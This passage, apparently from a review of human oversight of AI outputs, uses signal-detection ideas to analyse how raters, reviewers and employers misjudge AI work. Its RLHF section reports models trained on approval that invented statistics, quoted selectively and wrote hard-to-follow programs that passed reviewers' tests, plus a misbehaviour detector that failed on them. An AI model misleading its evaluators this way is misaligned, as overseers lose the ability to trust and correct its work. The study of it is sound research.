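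The value of an identification depends heavily on this caution. In Thompson's signal detection model, fitted to the data from Ulery and colleagues, the examiners' threshold is 2.97 standard deviations above the average similarity of non-matching prints. The table shows how the results change if the threshold falls while the curves stay the same. The likelihood ratio is the share of matching pairs that examiners identify as matches divided by the share of non-matching pairs that they wrongly identify as matches. The last column is based on a 1% chance, before the comparison, that the candidate was the source.

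| Threshold | Matches identified | Non-matches identified | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an identified candidate is the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | 430 | 81% |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | 230 | 70% |
| 2.50 | 75% | 0.62% | 120 | 55% |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | 37 | 27% |

Thompson gives slightly higher likelihood ratios, of about 500, 250 and 39 for thresholds of 2.97, 2.75 and 2, but the pattern is the same. Lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2.75, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, doubles the rate of false identifications and adds only five percentage points to the rate of correct ones. The examiner reports "identification" in either case, so a jury can't tell which threshold she used.

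An examiner may not know that her threshold has moved. Thompson cites research in which irrelevant information about a case changed examiners' decisions. A suspect's confession, for instance, makes him more likely to be guilty but has no bearing on how similar the two prints are. Gibb and Riemen describe more ordinary pressures, such as an investigator who wants a name quickly or a first examiner who tells the second that the case is easy. A software team could put the same pressure on a code reviewer by telling her that a program has passed every test and has to ship today.

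A growing database can make an identification weaker evidence even if the examiner's threshold stays the same. In Thompson's model, if wrong candidates looked half a standard deviation more similar to the crime-scene print, the false identification rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.68% and the likelihood ratio would fall from 430 to about 95. The examiner could bring the rate back to 0.15% by raising her threshold by the same amount, but she would then identify only 51% of true matches instead of 64%.

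A steady rate of false identifications could therefore mean that the task has become harder and examiners have become stricter. The two FBI studies don't show whether this happened. Examiners identified about 32% of the matching pairs in the earlier study and 63% in the later one, whereas stricter examiners would have identified fewer. But the earlier test included many poor-quality prints by design, and these make matches harder to identify however strict the examiner is.

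### Practice on close non-matches

Examiners could also try to get better at recognising close non-matches, but they have had little chance to practise. Eldridge and colleagues explain that training and proficiency tests rarely include such pairs because they take a long time to find. Examiners shared examples from their own cases, but nobody knew for certain whether the prints came from different people.

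Eldridge and colleagues therefore built a library in which the true source of every crime-scene-style print is known. They collected about 5,500 prints from 100 volunteers, and police agencies in several countries searched their databases for the most similar prints from other people. Ten experts chose areas of skin that seemed likely to produce look-alikes, such as places where many ridges end in the same direction. Examiners can use the library to learn which kinds of print are most likely to mislead them.

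Developers could build a similar library for code reviewers from faulty programs that earlier reviewers approved. They would have to update it with each new model, whereas the fingerprint examples will stay useful as long as searches return the same kinds of look-alike.

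## Experiments in judging whether an AI's answer is correct

People who judge an AI's answer often lack the time or knowledge to check all of it. To find out what they rely on instead, researchers have changed the wording, length or format of answers and measured whether ratings changed. One team also trained models on stand-ins for human approval and tested whether people then caught fewer of the models' mistakes.

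### Assertive and cautious wording

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write some outputs authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, and others cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers marked the outputs that contained errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them more carefully.

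The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive outputs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The crowdworkers had treated caution as a sign of error, although it was weakly associated with accuracy in this set.

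The researchers expected certain results, so they describe their own checks as a useful estimate rather than an unbiased standard. The crowdworkers also had little reason to look things up. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. At the study's typical hourly rate, that paid for less than three minutes of work.

Hosking's team also included some outputs that answered a different request from the one on the screen. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these outputs, even though whether an output's facts are true doesn't depend on the request. They seem to have formed a bad overall impression and let it affect their judgment of each specific fault. If a good impression works the same way, removing a model's obvious faults will make people less suspicious of its facts, even if the facts are no more accurate.

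A separate group rated the overall quality of outputs from one to five, much as raters do for RLHF. Refusals to answer lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Assertive outputs tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this could partly be because good answers sound assertive.

### Length, references and stated certainty

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied three academics who rated answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The academics tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the pages did not exist. One academic criticized an answer that the researchers considered clear and complete, saying the data were "not fully justified as the response is too brief". Another question was about changes to a UNESCO charter that the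 researchers had invented. Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three academics objected.

These observations suggest which cues people use but not how much difference each one makes. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they often disagreed. For example, one gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance, another gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest. The long answers also differed from the short ones in many ways besides length.

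Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of AI explanations directly. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions. The models explained each answer in nine versions, combining three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest version gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Each participant saw one version for each question and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

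Participants trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, where 0.5 is chance. In the simplest signal detection model, those values correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

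Stated certainty also strongly affected trust, and Steyvers and colleagues found a way to make it useful. The probabilities that language models assigned to their possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only about 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers then kept only the ratings from cases where the stated certainty happened to match the model's own probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases because stated certainty, which they used as before, was now a more valid cue.

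Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, so they had few alternatives to surface cues. They chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Experts would probably depend less on length. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models answered only about half of the exam questions correctly. Some of the participants' overconfidence may reflect this unusually hard set of questions.

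Later work found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37% of questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. Reading the AI's explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they probably trusted it too little and would have done better to accept its answer every time. The explanation seems to have made people surer of their decisions, including decisions to reject good advice.

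People without help may at least know that they are guessing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims. Those who worked unaided reported low confidence, while those given AI explanations or retrieved passages reported an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong.

The evidence on formatting is much thinner. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response had headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. They preferred the formatted response 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so they may have had no preference. They were also judging which response they preferred, not which one was correct.

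### Explanations that people can check

Showing people the work behind an AI's answer can also help them judge whether it is correct. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) asked people to rate the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data. The statements came with the code behind them, with citations to the steps of the analysis, or with no explanation. Compared with no explanation, both code and citations tended to raise the ratings of correct statements and lower the ratings of incorrect ones.

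Steyvers and colleagues found the opposite for length. A longer explanation only adds text from the same model, which a reader who doesn't know the subject can't test. A citation to a particular step in the analysis lets the reader check that step and see the mistake. The academics in the study by Oliveira and colleagues could have used references the same way, but they seem to have paid more attention to the number of references than to their contents.

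The citations may have made the chatbot seem less reliable overall, because they made its errors easier to see. A developer who trained a chatbot to maximise users' overall ratings might therefore remove the citations that helped users judge its statements.

### Testing evaluators before and after RLHF

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which cues to change. Wen and colleagues instead let training change them, by giving evaluators a model's outputs from before and after RLHF and measuring how often the evaluators caught its mistakes.

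The experiments used two tasks. The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and an evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so at an ordinary reading speed an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage in that time. The 35 evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through a freelancing website.

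The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

The researchers started with two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and taught them to imitate human arguments and programs. They then trained them further with one of three rewards:

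- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments about the same kind of passage.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programming, the reward was simply whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers chose the programming reward because they had no large set of human ratings to learn from. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests predicted an evaluator's verdict (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (0.63), and better than passing the full set of tests did (0.49).

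Evaluators then judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had produced each output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

### More approval without more correct answers

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
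|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. They calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

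If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more of the correct outputs. The table allows a rough check, because an extra approval adds a mistake when the output is wrong and removes one when it is correct. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistakes rose by 14.4, so if correctness stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, in the reading task with the general reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 8 points and approvals of correct answers by about 1. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points while approvals of correct answers fell by about 5. In all three cases, evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

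With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance, partly because "I'm not sure" was scored as disagreeing with the model. An evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer was therefore marked wrong.

Most evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained: nine of the ten programmers, and 71% of the reading evaluators when training used the task-specific reward and 76% when it used the general one. The programming result is statistically weaker (p = 0.049) because there were so few programmers.

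### How the wrong outputs changed

Before RLHF, many wrong answers in the reading task came with arguments that revealed the error. One argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while later ones looked authoritative. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted the passage selectively, so an evaluator could find the quotation there and still be misled.

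Wrong programs changed in a similar way. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer of the crash-prone lines that many evaluators looked for first.

The trained model's programs were not necessarily more correct. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, while the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the error in the starting model's program because it was divided into clear parts. The trained model's program had nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so evaluators wrote their own tests instead, and it passed them all.

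Training had therefore removed the evaluators' usual cues and also made it harder to follow a program's logic, which is a better method because it doesn't require guessing which input will break the program. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and a more complicated structure, so evaluators depended more on their own simple tests. Training didn't reward the model for writing readable code.

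### Whether the evaluators noticed

Reduced effort does not explain why the evaluators missed more errors. Those doing the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But they were already close to the ten-minute limit, so they could not have worked much longer if the task became harder.

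In the reading task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. Programmers also approved more wrong answers, but they mostly gave the additional approvals 75% confidence. The researchers suggest that the programmers were more careful because they knew the problems were difficult.

The payment scheme makes the programmers' caution more convincing. A programmer who claimed 100% confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while one who claimed 75% earned $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one. Even with a 50% chance of being right, a programmer would earn $5 on average by claiming 100% and $3 by claiming 75%. Programmers who chose 75% were giving up expected earnings, so they probably had real doubts, yet they still approved the programs. The reading evaluators' pay did not depend on their stated confidence, so their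 claims of certainty are harder to interpret.

Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### Training on correct answers instead

To test whether any further training makes a model's errors harder to spot, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. These models became more accurate, and the evaluators' miss rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward caused most of the earlier increase in missed errors.

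People recognised the improvement better in the programming task than in the reading task. Programmers became more confident and better calibrated, but evaluators in the reading task often chose "I'm not sure" because the reward had improved the answers without improving the arguments for them. A reviewer who depends on an argument may fail to recognise a correct answer when the argument is poor.

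Developers who now reward programs for passing automatic tests are closer to this version of the experiment, provided the tests are thorough. If the tests cover only easy inputs, the reward is much like the one that misled the programmers.

### An objection to the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that, during RLHF for the reading task, the model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimate that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it didn't see the passage at all. The model could still earn more reward by arguing more persuasively. When the critics repeated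 the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then reran the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the full passages, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from showing the model the full passages.

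A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is partly persuasive, since their own evaluators could read only a fraction of each passage. But a hurried person can still search the text for a name or a quotation, so a reward model with no text is a more extreme case.

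The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models much more than it weakens the experiment's findings about people. Even with the full passages, the evaluators missed far more wrong answers once the arguments stopped contradicting themselves, regardless of how training had caused that change. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the wrong answers from their more accurate model would also have been harder to catch.

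People might have been better off with that model even if evaluators approved all its wrong answers. If it is right 70% of the time, 30% of its outputs would be approved errors. The original model was right about half the time after training with the general reward, and evaluators approved about 70% of its wrong answers, so about 35% of its outputs were approved errors.

The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Training cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the model was trained to pass simple tests and its programs were then judged by people who relied on simple tests, so the result is unsurprising. But a developer who rewarded a model for writing programs that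 such reviewers accept would create the same incentive.

### What happens with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this before-and-after comparison with human evaluators and a current model. Wen and colleagues used models from around 2023 that are tiny by today's standards. Current models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, but they write much better arguments for the wrong answers they still give.

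In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. It was more persuasive than humans who were paid to do the same, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but fewer than half of the quiz takers followed it to the wrong ones. The model was told to persuade people, so the result shows what it can do when asked, not what ordinary training leads it to do.

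*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how RLHF affects a model's responses. After RLHF, more than 80% of the responses received the highest possible rating. In a shopping-assistant test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were technically true but misleading. This fits the idea that training on approval favours a persuasive style, but counting misleading statements doesn't show whether readers believed them.

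Developers are well placed to run the missing experiment because they can save copies of a model before and after each stage of training. They could give reviewers faulty outputs from both copies, mixed with correct ones, and compare how often the reviewers miss the faults from each copy. Establishing which outputs are correct would be the main expense.

Future experiments should also vary the time limit, which Wen and colleagues held fixed. If reviewers with two hours catch the errors that reviewers with ten minutes miss, the outputs still contain usable cues and reviewers need more time. If the extra time makes no difference, they will need better tools or a different method.

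## Evidence from real use: votes, manuscripts, job applications and code

In the experiments on correctness, researchers chose the answers, the judges and the time limit, whereas people who vote on chatbots, review papers, hire freelancers or approve code decide for themselves how much care to take. Records of their decisions can show whether a sign of quality remained informative after AI tools spread, although these records rarely include ground truth.

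### Cheap signals and vanished mistakes

Bad teeth no longer help people identify AI portraits because image generators have stopped drawing them. A cue can also become less useful because anyone can now produce it with little effort. Before chatbots, an applicant who wanted to tailor a letter to a job advertisement had to read the advertisement and spend time writing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, explain the value of such letters with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. More capable applicants find it easier to write a tailored letter, so they are more likely to think it worth the effort. An employer can therefore learn something about an applicant's ability from the letter, even if the job involves no writing.

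Suppose half the applicants for a job are able, and 80% of the able ones and 20% of the others tailor their letters. Four in five tailored letters then come from able applicants. If a writing tool raises both shares to 95%, only half of the tailored letters come from able applicants, the same proportion as in the whole pool. A tailored letter then no longer helps an employer identify able applicants, whereas bad teeth are still a reliable sign when they appear.

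As crude bugs disappear from AI-written code, reviewers lose a way to judge it but at least get better programs. Employers get no such benefit when AI makes cover letters easy to write, because the letters become less informative while the applicants' skill stays the same.

### Votes on chatbot answers

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind the site, added the style of the answers to this calculation:

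log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style weights × style differences)

The style differences cover length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so 20 words against 40 is a much bigger gap than 500 against 520. The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate them because the same two models are compared on many requests, and the gap in length between their answers varies from request to request.

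In LMSYS's analysis, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. LMSYS used "normalized" differences, which usually means that the weights are per standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

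| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Two small models had therefore ranked alongside much larger ones partly because of how they presented their answers. The top model stayed first, so style didn't fully explain the rankings.

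The main weakness of this analysis is that a longer answer may also be a better one. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step. If voters reward the reasoning, controlling for length removes credit the model deserved. The votes also record which answer people preferred, and nobody independently checked which was correct. The analysis is good evidence that voters respond to length, or to something that goes with it, but it can't show how often this misleads them. The laboratory finding that longer explanations raise trust without helping people recognise right answers suggests that length sometimes misleads them.

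Arena's *Sentiment Control* later controlled for emojis and tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of the plainer Claude 3.7.

The Llama model shows how quickly developers can exploit a known preference. It placed second on the ordinary ranking but fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They then tightened their rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports that developers test models privately on the site and publish only some of the scores. A developer who tests ten versions and publishes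 only the highest score may be choosing the luckiest version, or the one whose style voters like most.

The site's operators have adjusted more visibly than its voters. Arena's *FAQ* still lists style control in its ranking method. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped using style control to rank web-search answers in August 2025 because style affects those votes differently. In May 2026, it corrected for two more biases in votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. These corrections change how the site interprets votes, but voters can still reward length. LMSYS published one set of weights for all its votes, so we can't tell whether style now influences voters less than it did.

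Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens during use, such as whether people download the files or express disapproval. One of these measures scored how well a model fixed an error after the user pointed it out, so it gave the newest models no credit for needing correction less often. In September 2026, Arena replaced it with a measure that scores every response that can be judged.

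### Complex writing in scientific papers

Arena's voters may be comparing answers they requested out of curiosity, but peer reviewers decide whether research deserves publication. Reviewers have traditionally taken good writing as some evidence of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still holds for papers written with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers shared without waiting for peer review, posted to three large online repositories between January 2018 and June 2024.

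To estimate which authors had used a language model, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, which depends on the length of sentences and words. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

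More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for longer words, certain elaborate clauses and promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, which is important because the conference data include rejected papers and don't depend on how quickly a journal publishes.

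Complex prose, like a tailored letter, is a signal that now takes little effort to produce. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, and an author can now get such prose without thinking any harder about the research. That alone would only reduce the relationship between complexity and publishability to zero, so the reversal needs another explanation. Perhaps authors with weaker results leave more of the writing to a model, which makes their papers both more complex and less publishable.

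Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Their data don't measure the quality of the research directly, because publication and review scores are themselves reviewers' judgments. If complex prose had fooled reviewers, the most complex AI-assisted papers should have done well, but they did worse. Reviewers may have looked past the prose to the research. They may also have recognised a chatbot's style, as frequent chatbot users did in the experiments on AI text, and marked down sound papers for it. Someone would have to check the research itself to tell these explanations apart, for example by rerunning the analyses in a sample of papers.

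The results also depend on the detection method, which covered only abstracts and probably missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily. If careful authors edit more, the method will have counted many of the better AI-assisted papers as unassisted, making the AI-assisted group look worse than it is.

It is unclear whether reviewers adjusted to the reversed cue. To use it, they would need to know which authors had used AI, because complex prose is a good sign in papers written without AI and a bad sign in papers written with it. If reviewers can't tell which papers are which, the two relationships partly cancel out. Reviewers also have more to read, because after authors began using language models, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, relative to similar authors who hadn't. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will instead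 rely on the author's reputation or university. Those cues are harder to fake but may be weak evidence of a particular paper's quality.

### Tailored proposals from freelancers

Employers can check their judgments of applicants, because they see whether the person they hired did the job. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Employers couldn't see whether an applicant had used the website's tool.

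The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18. Five questions, which counted double, covered how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had understood its goal. Four covered general qualities such as clear English. Proposals that nearly copied the applicant's other proposals got no points for tailoring. The website also recorded the time between an applicant opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

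| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completed job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were also more likely to do the job well once hired. The proposal was useful mainly because it showed effort. Proposals from the website's tool averaged 11.9 points, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted a good result, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal.

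Among hired freelancers, proposals clearly lost validity. The later sample contains only 1,659 of these freelancers, but that is enough to rule out an effect much above half a percentage point per extra point. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, however. An employer who hires someone with a poor proposal probably saw another strength, such as good reviews, and this makes proposals look less informative than they are. This bias should have been stronger before ChatGPT, when employers gave proposals more weight, so it can't easily explain the fall in validity.

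Employers adjusted quickly. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its tool. The adjustment seems incomplete, because employers still gave each point about a third of its old weight when the score no longer predicted how the job would go.

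Employers probably didn't learn this mainly from bad hires. The sample from before ChatGPT contains fewer than two jobs per employer on average, though some employers will have posted other kinds of job as well. They could learn more from the list of applicants. After ChatGPT, the average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and many more of them were long and closely tailored. Employers who had used a chatbot could guess that applicants were using one too. People who judge one output at a time don't get this warning, because they don't see many outputs together.

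Another possible explanation is that employers with twice as many applications read each proposal less carefully. Their choices would then depend less on tailoring even if they still believed in it, and the records don't include their beliefs.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by modeling the pre-ChatGPT market and simulating what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were no worse off, because the lower wages made up for the weaker hires.

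These figures come from a simulated market, not actual hiring. Galdin and Silbert inferred each freelancer's ability from the prices and effort in the records, and their simulation assumes that employers find no replacement for the lost cue. That may be realistic for this website, where reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. A company that can interview or test applicants would lose less.

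Making writing easier may even help employers in some cases. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, conclude that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease the mistakes evaluators make. For instance, a tool that corrects everyone's English could help an employer who used to reject good programmers for clumsy grammar. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without leading to more interviews. Most of the improvement came in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves, but they can act on this preference only if they can recognise such letters.

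### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Code review most closely resembles supervising AI systems, because the reviewer judges whether the work itself is sound. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

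| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewing person left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues compared each developer before and after they started using AI, and compared those changes with coworkers' in the same months. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools, with the cause of the rest uncertain. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The total number of changes had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

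The share of the company's code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If careful human review had been catching a lot of faulty code, weaker review should soon have led to many more reversals. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they count against the simple prediction that weaker review of AI work quickly leads to visible failures.

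It is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch faults, because better code can offset worse reviewing. If AI tools cut the share of seriously faulty changes from 10% to 4% while reviewers went from missing a fifth of them to missing half, the company would have to undo 2% of proposed changes in both periods. The AI reviewers could also have caught faults that people missed.

Growth in the number of changes makes the share of reversals look lower than it is, because the company compares reversals of older changes with a larger number of new ones. Reversals per developer still rose by about 40%, while all changes rose by about 80%. He and his colleagues also warn that reversals miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so faults that lack surface cues are the least likely to appear in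 these figures.

Code reviewers are probably losing both kinds of cue. Models make fewer of the crude errors that reviewers used to catch at a glance, and they let developers produce tidy code and a clear description of each change with almost no effort. A clear description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but a developer can now submit one without having read the code closely.

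The company adjusted by giving more of the review to AI, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically. We don't know whether its human reviewers changed what they looked for, because He and colleagues counted comments without analysing their content. The reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-authored code more readily than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

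The decline in comments may be due more to reviewers' workload than to the polished look of AI code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. If reviewers had relaxed only because AI code looks tidy, comments on other code should have fallen less. But the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of changes by the end of the period, so a model probably wrote some of the code that seemed human-written.

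## Which oversight methods depend less on surface cues

The software company that doubled its output kept up partly by giving more of its code review to AI tools. Such help is valuable if it raises the overseer's sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell faulty work from sound work. If it only shifts her criterion (c), how readily she flags a fault, she could have made that change without a tool. Studies of oversight methods often report how many faults people caught, which can rise with either change.

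### AI critiques for a human checker

A model's critique can help a human judge because faults are often easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reviewer might never think to run a program on an empty list. If she reads in a critique that an empty list makes the program crash, she can test that herself, however tidy the code looks.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They had people write some summaries with a hidden flaw, and asked others to list every problem they could find. People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people who also saw eight model critiques.

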